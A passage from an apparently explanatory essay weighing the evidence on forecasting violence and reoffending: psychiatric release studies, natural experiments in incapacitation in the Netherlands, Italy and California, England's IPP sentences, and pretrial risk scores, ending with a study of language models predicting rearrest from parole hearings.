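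Few of the patients went straight home, so much of this good behaviour took place while nurses were supervising them. But those who went home also committed little recorded violence. Of 121 patients who had been free for an average of two and a half years, nine had a new conviction, only one of them for a violent act.

Convictions miss much of the violence, however. Cocozza and Steadman looked at the conduct of 98 of the released patients and found that 14 had been violent. The police had arrested only seven of them, while the other seven had gone back to hospital for much the same behaviour.

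The Dixon case led to the release of a similar group in Pennsylvania. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby found that 14% of 438 former patients were known to have injured somebody within four years. The similar results in the two states make it less likely that New York's patients were unusual.

The *Baxstrom* ruling is especially good evidence because it applied to everyone New York was holding on these terms. No judge could release the safest patients and keep the rest, so the selective labels problem hardly arises. If New York had won the case and kept all 967, it would have held about 770 people who assaulted nobody in order to restrain about 190 who did.

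The evidence from the Baxstrom and Dixon patients has two limits. The state had treated all of them as dangerous, so there is no group of supposedly safe patients to compare them with. The results show that most of the detained patients were harmless, but not whether psychiatrists could have told the harmless ones from the others. The patients were also mostly middle-aged when they were released. Some had probably been dangerous when they were admitted, and a forecast made in their twenties may have been right at the time. This does not justify New York still holding the Baxstrom patients in 1966, but it makes the findings a poor guide to what a 22-year-old will do next year.

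Cocozza and Steadman did find that age and criminal history helped predict which patients would be violent. They scored each patient's criminal history from 0 to 15, using juvenile records, the number of arrests, convictions for violent crimes and the gravity of the original offence. Of the 98 patients in their sample, 36 were under 50 and scored 5 or more. Eleven of those 36 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Holding the 36 would have stopped most of the violence, but it would also have confined 25 people who were not violent.

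Even with this information, a forecaster who wanted the fewest errors should have predicted that nobody would be violent. That prediction would have been wrong 14 times, compared with 28 times for flagging the 36. This comparison gives equal weight to missing a violent person and wrongly flagging someone. Like RAND's scale, the rule would probably do worse on new people.

### Patients whom the clinicians wanted to keep

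Harry Kozol's Massachusetts study has a comparison group, which the Baxstrom and Dixon studies lack. His team worked at a centre for dangerous offenders in Bridgewater, where most patients had convictions for sex crimes. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each man separately, gave him a full set of psychological tests and compiled his life history. They then advised the court whether to release him. The court released 386 men whom the team thought safe and 49 whom it thought dangerous.

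| | Committed a serious assault | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team advised against release | 17 | 32 | 49 |
| Team advised release | 31 | 355 | 386 |
| Total | 48 | 387 | 435 |

The team was wrong about 65% of the men it wanted to keep (the false discovery rate). Still, this group was more than four times as likely as the others to commit a serious assault, and the team wrongly flagged only 8% of the men who did not commit one. But it approved the release of 31 of the 48 men who went on to attack somebody.

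Kozol and his colleagues concluded that clinicians can reliably diagnose dangerousness. Steadman objects that the two groups did not have the same amount of time to offend. Among the men treated at the centre, those the team approved for release had been free for 5 to 11 months, and those it had wanted to keep had been free for 18 to 24 months. The published figures don't show how long the rest had been free. Men who are free for longer have more chances to attack someone, so part of the fourfold difference, perhaps a large part, may have nothing to do with the team's judgement.

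Selective labels are a problem here too, because judges decided which men to release against the team's advice and presumably picked those who seemed the better risks. The men who stayed locked up may have been more dangerous than the 49 who got out, in which case the team was right more often than the study suggests.

The Patuxent Institution in Maryland held similar patients, and each of those in the study had at least three years of treatment there. The court released 286 patients against the advice of the psychiatric staff. Of those who went directly home, 46% had a new offence on FBI records within three years, as did 39% of those who first had a period of conditional release. Among patients whose release the staff had supported, 7% offended again. This gap may overstate the staff's foresight, because the patients they supported also remained under supervision on parole and kept seeing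 therapists, and the supervision may have prevented some crimes. Because the study counted any new offence, it can't show how well the staff predicted violence.

Cocozza and Steadman avoided several of these difficulties by studying New York defendants whom courts had found unfit for trial in 1971 and 1972. Two psychiatrists examined each defendant, and they judged 60% to be dangerous. Defendants judged dangerous and those judged not dangerous all went to secure hospitals, and many from each group were later released. Over three years the two groups behaved similarly. In the first hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" defendants assaulted someone, compared with 36% of the others. After release, the police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants (14%) and 11 of the 70 others (16%) for a violent crime. With groups this small, chance could hide a real difference of several percentage points,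 but Cocozza and Steadman found no sign that the psychiatrists could tell who was dangerous.

Monahan shows that arrests are a weak measure of violence. In a survey of eight American cities in the 1970s, victims had reported only 40 to 50% of violent crimes to the police. The police then made an arrest in about half of reported rapes and 27% of reported robberies. They also took some violent people to hospital instead of arresting them. In Los Angeles, a third of the people the police brought to one psychiatric unit had been aggressive, and the police had arrested none of the aggressive ones.

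How much missed arrests change the error rate depends on how many violent acts each violent person commits. Suppose each act has a one-in-four chance of leading to an arrest. If every violent defendant in the "dangerous" group committed just one, then a 14% arrest rate would mean that 56% of the group had been violent, and the psychiatrists would have been right about most of them. If each committed five, about three-quarters of them would be arrested at least once, and only 18% of the group would have been violent. In either case, the police would have missed crimes in both groups in the New York study, so the psychiatrists' forecasts could be better than they look only if the police were worse at catching violent defendants in the "dangerous" group.

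### "One out of three"

Monahan reviewed this research in his 1981 monograph and wrote that the best studies showed psychiatrists and psychologists were right in "no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". He limited this finding to forecasts covering several years, for people in institutions who had a mental illness and had already been violent, but others soon quoted it as a general rule. Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior* quotes a 1982 brief in which the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that long-term forecasts were wrong in at least two cases out of three. When the Court decided Thomas Barefoot's case the next year, the majority called Monahan the leading thinker on the subject, and the dissent relied on his figure.

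In *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, Mossman (2000) thinks this made clinicians look worse than they were. Only 11% of Kozol's 435 men committed a serious assault, and when the base rate is that low, even a fairly good forecaster raises many false alarms. Mossman therefore re-analysed four of the long-term studies using the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the base rate. The AUC is the chance that a forecaster would rate a randomly chosen violent person as riskier than a randomly chosen non-violent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

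Kozol's team scored 0.76 and the Patuxent staff 0.82. The psychiatrists who examined the New York defendants scored 0.48, and another study by Steadman gave 0.58. The average was 0.67, close to the 0.69 Mossman found for forecasts covering only the next few days. He concluded that clinicians do better than chance even over several years, and reported that Monahan had come to agree.

But Mossman's long-term average depends heavily on two studies, Kozol and Patuxent, in which unequal time at risk or supervision may have exaggerated the clinicians' skill. In the other two, the clinicians' forecasts were close to guessing. He also had to assume the shape of each curve, because the clinicians had given only a yes or a no about each patient. His evidence for forecasts over days and months is firmer. None of this makes one in three a wrong description of the long-term forecasts that states had been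 using to confine people.

### Forecasts in Texas death-penalty cases

Under the Texas law that applied to Barefoot, a jury could impose death only if every juror agreed that the defendant would be a continuing violent threat to society. Prosecutors often called psychiatrists to testify on this question. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Experts Say Texas Future Dangerousness Concept Is Based on Junk Science* reports that one of them, James Grigson, testified in 167 capital cases. He was one of the two psychiatrists at Barefoot's trial.

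Nobody can check such a forecast once the prisoner has been executed. But between 1974 and 1988, 92 of the condemned prisoners had their sentences commuted to life imprisonment. *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, by Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen, compares their later conduct with that of capital murderers whom juries had not judged dangerous and had sent to prison for life. Most of the prisoners behaved well. Two of the 92 killed again, one in prison and one after release.

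Someone can be a continuing threat without killing anybody, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how often the juries were right about these prisoners. The men also had fewer potential victims and more guards in prison than they would have had outside. But the juries' alternative to execution was life in prison, so the men's behavior there is a fair test of whether execution was needed to protect other people.

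The Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* examined predictions by experts rather than juries, in 155 cases where prosecution experts had said that the defendant would be violent again. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the experts were wrong 95% of the time and right in only about eight cases. The Service, a nonprofit that represents condemned prisoners, had an interest in that result. The 95% figure is probably also somewhat too high, since people under a death sentence live in close custody, prison staff do not see every assault, and an execution ends the follow-up. Still, the true error rate would have to be far lower to justify the certainty with which experts like Grigson testified.

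### Six thousand California prisoners

Nearly all of these forecasts came from the judgement of clinicians or jurors. Gottfredson and Gottfredson (1991), in *Criminal Violence and Incapacitation*, tested statistical forecasts over a longer period. In 1988 they collected the criminal records of more than 6,000 men who had been in California's prisons in 1962 and 1963. Unlike RAND's survey, the study tested forecasts based on information from before each man's release. The men had spent an average of 21 years in the community, so the researchers could see what both high-risk and low-risk men did.

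The men's records showed more than 30,000 arrests. Over half were for what the Gottfredsons call nuisance offences, such as drunken driving, gambling and breaking parole rules, but the later charges also included 184 for homicide and 2,084 for assault. Nearly a third of the men never went back to prison or jail.

The Gottfredsons used half of the men to build formulas for predicting these outcomes and the other half to check them. Their formula for the total number of arrests, based on items such as age, earlier imprisonment and opiate use, accounted for 16% of the differences between the men. The formula for arrests for crimes against people accounted for 6%, and the one for the seriousness of the first new offence accounted for less than 1%. So the formulas did worst on violence, the outcome most often used to justify longer confinement.

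An earlier attempt in California went even worse. Ernst Wenk and his colleagues reported that the state used case histories and psychiatric reports to sort more than 7,000 parolees, and marked 1,630 of them as potentially aggressive. Within a year, the rate of violent crime was 3.1 per thousand in that group, or about five men, and 2.8 per thousand among the rest.

The oldest tool, California's Base Expectancy scale, gave the best result. It was developed in 1961, before any of these men were released. Twenty-six years later, its scores had a correlation of 0.32 with whether a man had returned to custody, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An eight-year follow-up of other prisoners had found the same correlation. None of the new formulas did much better when the Gottfredsons tested them on the second half of the men. A few facts about a prisoner can therefore help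 predict whether he will return to custody over the next quarter of a century, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between men in whether they returned.

Two other findings weaken the case for long predictive sentences. Arrest rates fell steeply with age, and men of 25 or younger had about three times the rate of men over 50. Long terms therefore continue into years when many men would have offended less anyway. The men rarely kept to one kind of crime. Whatever a man's last offence had been, his next arrest was most likely to be for a nuisance offence. Locking up people convicted of assault would therefore prevent some assaults, but it would mostly prevent minor offences and confine many men who would not offend again.

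About a fifth to a quarter of the men's records were unusable, partly because the state had purged its files. The Gottfredsons compared the men without usable records with the rest and found little sign of serious bias. Their study also relied on arrests, which have the gaps Monahan described. Those gaps probably make the formulas seem less accurate than they are, because whether a man is arrested depends partly on luck that no formula could predict.

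The Gottfredsons still saw a use for forecasting. They proposed "selective deinstitutionalization", in which a crowded prison system would use scores to decide whom to release early. They thought their formulas were accurate enough for that, but not for lengthening anyone's sentence. If Allen were wrongly scored as high-risk, he would serve only the sentence he already had. He could still complain that Baker went home early for an equal crime, and a man wrongly scored as low-risk might hurt someone after his early release. But no harmless person would spend longer in prison than without the scores, provided that legislators did not raise everyone's sentences because they expected low scorers to get out early.

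## Evidence from laws that lengthened or cut confinement

RAND's 1982 projection of 15% fewer robberies in California relied on prisoners' own accounts of their past. Comparing places with many prisoners to places with few can't test such a projection, because a city in a crime wave sends more people to prison. It can therefore have both more prisoners and more crime, even if imprisoning each extra person prevents some crime. Comparing prisoners with free people can't test it either, because the two groups may differ in how often they would offend.

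Studying a sudden change in the law or a mass release largely avoids this problem. If a government frees a third of its prisoners on one day, for reasons unrelated to that month's crime, and thefts jump the next month, the release is the likely cause. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, or quasi-experiment. Roodman (2017) argues in *The impacts of incarceration on crime* that it is much better to compare Los Angeles the day after a reform with Los Angeles the day before than with San Francisco.

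In July 2001 Maryland's sentencing guidelines stopped counting the juvenile records of defendants aged 23 to 25, who then served 222 fewer days on average. The economist Emily Owens estimated when 73 of these people would have left prison under the old guidelines, then counted their arrests between their actual release and that date. Police arrested them at a rate of 2.8 times a year, more than half of the time for drug offences. After allowing for unreported and unsolved crimes, Owens estimated that each committed 2.9 serious violent or property crimes a year.

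Greenwood's scale also counted juvenile convictions and juvenile custody against an offender. In Maryland, the extra time people served because of a juvenile record prevented some crime, but not much per year in prison. Because the estimate rests on so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from almost none to more than five crimes prevented for each of those years.

### The Dutch law on prolific offenders

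The closest test of selective incapacitation comes from the Netherlands. From April 2001, a Dutch law allowed judges to imprison the most prolific offenders for about two years instead of the usual two months. Bushway's chapter *Incapacitation* describes the law as a last resort for people with at least ten serious offences who had not responded to treatment. The people sentenced under it had 31 earlier convictions on average, and a few had more than 300. In one survey, they admitted to committing an average of 256 crimes a year to pay for drugs.

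The government introduced the law in ten cities with many such offenders and extended it to the rest of the country after 2004. Vollaard (2013), in *Preventing crime through selective incapacitation*, compared monthly crime figures in those cities with figures from 21 cities that started later. He estimated that each year a prolific offender spent in prison under the law prevented about 44 thefts and burglaries, with a margin of error from roughly 16 to 72. By 2007 the law had cut theft by 25%. Assaults and sexual crimes did not change, which makes it less likely that crime was falling faster in the ten cities for some other reason.

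The ten cities had about 50% more crime than the others before the law began, and some may have been at a temporary peak. In a shorter essay, *Incapacitation* (2017), Roodman therefore calls this one of the weaker natural experiments he reviewed. But he doubts that a temporary peak explains the whole result, because the crime gap between the two groups of cities had widened only modestly before 2001 and narrowed much more afterwards.

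Another Dutch team, led by Nikolaj Tollenaar, compared individual offenders sentenced under the law with similar offenders who were not, and found that a year in prison prevented only about four crimes. Bushway suggests that Vollaard studied an earlier version of the law, which judges applied to a narrower group. Vollaard's figure may also include changes in offenders' behavior after release. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the tenfold difference, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

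Even so, the 25% reduction Vollaard reported is larger than the one RAND had projected for California, and the Netherlands achieved it by holding about 1,400 people, or 5% of its prisoners. The Dutch law only lengthened terms, so it didn't test RAND's proposal to offset long terms for high-risk robbers by shortening everyone else's.

The Dutch courts also selected people differently, by what they had repeatedly done rather than by their schooling or employment. This is close to what Miller and Morris call an anamnestic prediction. Someone with 31 convictions who has not responded to treatment will very probably steal again. Allen, with one robbery, would not have qualified. A desert theorist would still object to a sentence ten times the usual length for a theft, since von Hirsch thinks a long record should eventually stop adding to the punishment. But in a survey that Roodman cites, about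 60% of the offenders said they felt substantially better after the longer sentence, which included compulsory drug treatment, and few thought it unfair.

However, this certainty comes late, since many of the offenders were over 40 by 2001 and had been stealing for years. A court that acted after two or three convictions would catch such people earlier but would also hold more people who would have stopped stealing anyway. Bushway adds that the Dutch method would be harder to copy in the United States, because repeat offenders there spend so much time in prison that they take longer to build up a record that identifies them.

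### Italy's collective pardon

On 1 August 2006, Italy released more than a third of its 60,000 prisoners to relieve overcrowding. Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael compared monthly crime figures before and after the release. Thefts and robberies rose immediately, then declined as the prisons refilled over the next two or three years. Each person released accounted for about 18 reported crimes a year, most of them thefts. The figure might have been somewhat higher under an ordinary release, because any released prisoner convicted of a new crime also had to serve the rest of the old sentence.

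As the prisons refilled, locking up each new prisoner seemed to prevent about 47 crimes a year, more than twice as many as each released prisoner had committed. This may be partly because the released prisoners, who were nearly 39 on average, were older than those who replaced them. Roodman finds the difference believable, although the prisons took long enough to refill that other causes could have affected crime. If the difference is real, a state can prevent much more crime with the same number of cells by holding offenders who commit crimes more often. But Italy found these offenders because the police caught them for recent crimes, not because its courts used a forecast.

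### California's longer and shorter terms

California's three-strikes law of 1994 required a term of at least 25 years to life for people who committed a further felony after two serious or violent ones. Many of them would have gone to prison anyway. If a man would have served five years under the old law, the longer sentence prevents no additional crimes by him during those five years. Any immediate drop in crime must therefore come from deterrence. The benefit from incapacitation begins only after that, when he is older.

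By then he may well have stopped offending. In a study of arrests in Washington, DC, in the 1970s, around 8% of active offenders between about 30 and their early forties stopped each year. The share rose after that age. At 8% a year, more than half of active 30-year-olds would stop within ten years, so the second decade of a 25-year term prevents much less crime than the first. The people studied were mostly free, though, and prison might delay the jobs and relationships that help people stop.

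The law's deterrent effect also seems to have been small. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that lengthening sentences by 10% reduced crime by about 1%, and Roodman's reanalysis casts doubt on even that small effect.

In October 2011, after lawsuits over crowding, California reversed direction and began keeping people convicted of less serious offences out of state prisons. The number of state prisoners fell from about 160,000 to 139,000 in six months, while the number in county jails rose by about 2,000. Clear (2016), in *A Thug in Prison Can't Shoot Your Sister*, says the change had little discernible impact on crime, but also points out that counties still supervised some of those affected on probation and held others in jail.

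Magnus Lofstrom and Raphael compared California with a "synthetic California", an average of other states weighted to match California's earlier crime rates. When Roodman rebuilt this comparison, small changes in the method greatly changed the result. The effect nearly vanished when Nevada had a large weight, because crime rose there too. We can't tell from the data whether something was raising crime across the region or people whom California no longer imprisoned were committing crimes in Nevada.

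Roodman's best guess is that each year of confinement avoided led to 6.7 more reported property crimes in the short run and essentially no change in violent crime. He has some confidence in this estimate because a separate comparison of California counties produced similar results for car theft.

### Diminishing returns and replacement

The table shows how many reported crimes a year of confinement prevented in each place. It includes Steven Levitt's study of American states where lawsuits over crowding forced officials to slow prison growth.

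| Change | People affected | Reported crimes prevented per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch law, 2001 | Thieves with 31 convictions on average | 44 thefts and burglaries |
| Italian pardon, 2006 | More than a third of all prisoners | 18 crimes of all kinds |
| American crowding lawsuits, 1973–93 | Prisoners in many states | 7.9 violent and property crimes |
| California's reduction, 2011 | People convicted of less serious offences | 6.7 property crimes |
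| Maryland's guidelines, 2001 | People aged 23–25 with juvenile records | 1.4 violent and property crimes |

The studies counted different crimes in different countries, so small differences between their figures mean little. But the largest figure comes from the most narrowly chosen group, and the three smallest come from the United States, whose imprisonment rate was about seven times Italy's. A country that already holds its most active offenders can imprison more people only by adding less active ones. Bushway cites research by Rucker Johnson and Raphael that found effects similar to Levitt's for 1978 to 1990, but only about two crimes prevented per prisoner per year for 1992 to 2004, when far more Americans were in prison.

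Vollaard found the same pattern within the Netherlands. In cities that already held 20% of their prolific offenders, locking up one more prevented about a quarter less crime than in cities that held 9%. A successful pilot is therefore a poor guide to what a wider programme will achieve, and Bushway warns that early success nearly always leads officials to widen such programmes.

Prison also prevents less crime when someone else takes the prisoner's place, as happens most clearly in drug dealing. Between 1980 and 2000 the number of Americans imprisoned for drug crimes rose fifteenfold, yet by one estimate this raised the street price of cocaine by only 5–15%, which suggests that other dealers kept up the supply. Burglars don't compete for a limited number of houses in the way dealers compete for customers. If replacement were common among burglars, studies of a whole area's crime would find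 smaller effects than studies that follow individuals, because only the area's total includes the replacements' crimes. Bushway notes that the area studies have nearly always found larger effects.

### Crime after release

Someone who commits fewer crimes because he is in prison may commit more after he leaves. He can lose his job and meet other offenders in prison, or he can get drug treatment and training. Roodman reviewed about three dozen studies of imprisonment and crime, and obtained or reconstructed the data for eight. He found significant statistical problems in seven of them and came to a substantially different interpretation of four.

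His review includes five studies that measured crime both during and after imprisonment in the same setting. In four, imprisonment added at least as much crime after release as it prevented during the sentence. One of these looked at drug defendants in Washington, DC, who were assigned by chance to harsher or milder judges. Those with harsher judges spent more of the next four years in prison, where police could not arrest them for new crimes outside, but they were still at least as likely as the others to be rearrested in that time.

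Roodman concludes that imprisoning more people in the United States today would probably have no net effect on crime outside prison. He considers this uncertain, and some good evidence suggests that more imprisonment reduces crime. In 1970, California released randomly chosen prisoners six months early, and 11.2% of them returned to prison within two years, compared with 8.0% of those who served the full time. A study of Norway, where prisons are very different from American ones, also found that prison reduced later offending. Roodman was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded efforts to reduce imprisonment, so he also set out the best case against his own view. That case depends on accepting several studies' original results over his reanalyses.

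Holding a few very active offenders could still reduce crime even if the average effect of imprisonment is zero, and Roodman thinks the Dutch approach might work in America. But his finding means that false positives are more harmful, because imprisoning a harmless man on the basis of a forecast increases crime if prison makes him more likely to offend afterwards.

### Imprisonment for public protection

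England and Wales went much further than the Netherlands in relying on forecasts. From April 2005, judges could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP), a sentence with no fixed end, for a long list of violent and sexual offences, including robbery. The judge, usually with the help of a probation officer's report, had to decide whether there was a "significant risk" that the offender would cause serious harm by committing another listed offence. If an adult already had a conviction for a listed offence, the judge had to assume that the offender was dangerous unless this would be unreasonable.

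The judge also set a minimum term, called the tariff, to reflect the seriousness of the crime. Once the tariff ended, the Parole Board could release the prisoner only if it was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. Suppose a judge thought that Allen and Baker's robbery deserved five years, and that only Allen was dangerous. Baker would leave prison after two and a half years, because most prisoners were then released halfway through their sentences. Allen could apply to the Parole Board at the same point, but he might never be released.

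Unlike Floud and Young's protective sentence, IPP could apply to first offenders like Allen. It also did not meet the terms of Paul Robinson's proposal for detention after punishment, because IPP prisoners stayed in ordinary prisons and in practice had to show that they were safe.

The government had expected about 900 people to receive the sentence, but courts imposed it about 8,700 times. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026), 24 IPP prisoners had not yet been released in June 2005, 2,859 two years later and 6,078 at the peak in June 2012. Parliament narrowed the sentence in 2008 by removing the assumption of danger, giving judges more discretion and generally requiring a tariff of at least two years. It abolished the sentence for new cases in 2012 but left existing prisoners to serve it.

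Many could not get out because the Parole Board expected them to complete courses for which prisons had too few places. The European Court of Human Rights condemned this failure in 2012. They also could not show, while locked up, how they would behave outside.

On 30 June 2026, 856 IPP prisoners had never been released. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026), about eight in ten of those who had passed their tariff had been held for at least ten years beyond it. By 30 September the number who had never been released had fallen to 832. The Parole Board has presumably released the people it considered safest, so some of those who remain may be very dangerous. But their long detention doesn't prove the original forecasts were right, and official prisoner counts don't measure how much crime the sentence prevented.

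By 2024, campaigners had counted about 90 people who killed themselves in prison while serving the sentence. Suicide is more common in prison than outside, so we can't tell from the count alone how many of these deaths the sentence caused. Some prisoners also became seriously ill. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament in July 2025 reported that 233 prisoners were in hospital for treatment under mental health law at the end of 2024.

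Release did not end the sentence either. Probation officials can recall people who break the conditions of their release, and a recalled IPP prisoner may again be held indefinitely. In June 2026 there were 1,415 recalled IPP prisoners, many more than the number who had never been released. As with the parolees in Greenberg's study, a return to prison does not prove a new crime. Timpson (2026), in *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending*, reports that recalls fell from 619 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

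Recent reforms have mostly helped people who were already out of prison. Under a 2024 law, supervision ended automatically for 1,742 people, about a fifth of everyone sentenced to imprisonment for public protection. Further changes to speed up reviews of supervision took effect on 1 June 2026. In July a justice minister told the House of Lords that the sentence was "a stain on our justice system" but still defended the government's plan to prepare prisoners for release case by case (Hansard, *Imprisonment for Public Protection Prisoners*, 2026).

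Even plain legal errors went unnoticed for years. Rozenberg (2026), in *Flaw in the IPP system*, describes Niki Dean Haycock, who received an IPP sentence in 2006 for offences that did not qualify for one. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026, after he had spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a lawful sentence. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent 25 IPP cases to that court in 2026 as part of a review.

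On 30 August 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* that the government would end IPP sentences during the current Parliament, but that it would need time to balance fairness with public safety. The effect will depend on how soon the law changes. The Ministry of Justice projected that at least 520 never-released IPP prisoners would still be in custody in March 2030, according to The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail*.

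## Evidence from risk scores used in courts

An English judge considering imprisonment for public protection usually had a probation officer's written opinion of how dangerous the offender was, whereas many American judges get a numerical risk score. Much of the research on whether these scores help concerns two tools. Courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, has wider uses, and judges have consulted it at sentencing, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

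### From past cases to a recommendation

The designers of a score start with records of past cases. For the PSA they had 750,000, from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Laufer's *Compounding Injustice* (2019). They choose a label, the recorded outcome they want to predict, such as a new arrest before trial. A statistical program then fits a model by comparing cases that had this outcome with cases that didn't and working out how much weight to give each fact about a defendant. When a new defendant arrives, an official looks up the same facts, combines their weights and finds which band the total falls into.

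The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second set of rules turns these into a recommendation, such as requiring cash bail. Each county adapts these rules to its own laws, resources and tolerance for risk, so the same defendant could get different recommendations in two counties.

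COMPAS draws on a much longer list. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) describes its three scores, each from 1 to 10, as calculated from some of 137 possible inputs, including schooling, work and drug use. COMPAS could therefore rate Allen as riskier than Baker. The PSA would give them the same scores if they were the same age, because neither has a record and it doesn't use schooling or work.

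Neither tool resembles the AI systems that most people now use. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that machine-learning models are not widely used in courts, perhaps because they are harder to understand than a points scale.

### What the label counts

PBS Wisconsin followed a defendant named Armstrong through a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA scored his risk of missing court at 4 out of 6, did not flag him for violence, and recommended release without payment. Two months later he came to court and had no new crimes on his record, so the recommendation seemed right. But he could still have missed a later hearing, so that conclusion depends on when the follow-up ends. It also depends on whether missing a hearing matters as much as committing a crime.

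How risky the same people look depends on which outcome is counted. Advancing Pretrial, which supports courts that use the PSA, reports in *PSA Research* that 16% of defendants released in Fulton County, Georgia, missed a court date, 24% were arrested again, and 7% were arrested again for a violent crime. In Pierce County, Washington, the figures were 32.5%, 29.3% and 8.3%. A judge who hears only that a defendant is "high risk" may imagine violence, when a missed court date or an arrest for something minor is more likely.

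Even "new arrest" has several meanings. *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) reports a new arrest in 2,425 (31%) of the 7,946 cases that San Francisco's pretrial service handled in 2025. New Jersey reported 13.8% for people arrested in 2018, but it counted only arrests for indictable offences, which are the more serious ones, so the two figures don't show that San Francisco's defendants were more dangerous. Like the returns to prison in Greenberg's study, all of these labels partly record what officials did.

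### How accurate the scores are

The two newest validations of the PSA that Advancing Pretrial lists date from January 2023 and cover defendants booked into jail in 2017 and 2018. They report the AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The PSA scored 0.65 in Fulton County and 0.61 in Pierce County for new arrests, and 0.65 and 0.66 respectively for arrests for violent offenses. Researchers in this field call such results fair to good. The scores are close to the 0.67 Mossman found for clinicians forecasting violence over several years, although the people and outcomes differ too much for a direct comparison.

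An AUC doesn't measure how often people with a given score fail. In New Jersey, 9% of defendants with the lowest score for new crime were charged with a new offence before trial, compared with 53% of those with the highest. A judge would want to know about such a large difference, but also that 47% of the people with the highest score had no new charge before trial.

The violence flag shows the same pattern. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, 10.2% of defendants with the flag had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 3.6% of those without it. Flagged defendants were nearly three times as likely to be rearrested for a violent crime, but about 90% of them were not. All these figures cover only released defendants, because no one knows what detained defendants would have done if released.

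Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would reoffend. Each description gave seven facts, such as age, charge and earlier convictions. Participants were right about 62% of the time on average. When 20 of them voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well.

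The volunteers in that experiment had an advantage, because they learned after each guess whether it was right. Scientific American describes a later study in which Sharad Goel and others varied the experiment and found that algorithms usually did better than people. In one version, Goel's team supplied ten more facts about each defendant and gave no feedback. There, the volunteers were right 60% of the time and the risk tool 89%, according to Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020). This version is more like a real court, because judges seldom learn quickly how a case turned out. But 89% is hard to interpret without the base rate, since predicting that nobody will reoffend is also very accurate when few people do.

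Two equally accurate tools can give different predictions for the same person. If each classifies 70 of 100 prisoners correctly, but they are wrong about different people, their predictions would differ for 60 prisoners. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and finds that many models can match each other in overall accuracy while giving the same prisoner different predictions. It proposes a "lowest-risk policy", which resolves these differences in the prisoner's favour.

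This weakens a common defence of risk scores. Meehl's argument is a good reason to choose the rule with the best average results, but it is no reason to prefer one rule over another when their average results are equal. A prisoner who stays in prison because the prison service happened to pick one of those rules can fairly complain that nothing about him decided the outcome.

### Machines compared with judges

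Several studies have examined what would happen if officials followed an algorithm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. They calculated that following the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without changing the number of defendants jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates.

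Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To get round this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some New York judges release many more people than others, although all of them see similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and checked which of them the model would have jailed to match the stricter judges' numbers. The model's choices were better than the stricter judges' choices. The 25% and 42% figures are less certain, since they also depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records.

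Laqueur and Copus trained a model on 4,168 people whom New York's parole board had released and tested it on 6,784 whom the board had refused but who got out later (UC Davis Health, *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions*, 2023). They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of total or violent arrests, and could also have ended racial disparities in release.

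This is some of the best evidence that officials hold harmless people needlessly, because the researchers could see what the refused prisoners eventually did. Those prisoners were older by then, though, which may account for some of their good behaviour. Laqueur and Copus see an algorithm as a way to find faults in the board's decisions, not as a replacement for the board.

Both studies compare officials with a model on one outcome, but the officials may have had other aims. A parole board that denies parole to a murderer with a low risk score may be wrong about the danger he poses, or may think he hasn't yet served the time he deserves.

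### Language models as forecasters

A points scale can use only tabulated facts, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also use what people said. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven of these models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked how likely each prisoner was to be arrested again. They compared the answers with those of a conventional model trained on 91 administrative facts about each of 4,000 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted better than the conventional model, even though nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for this task.

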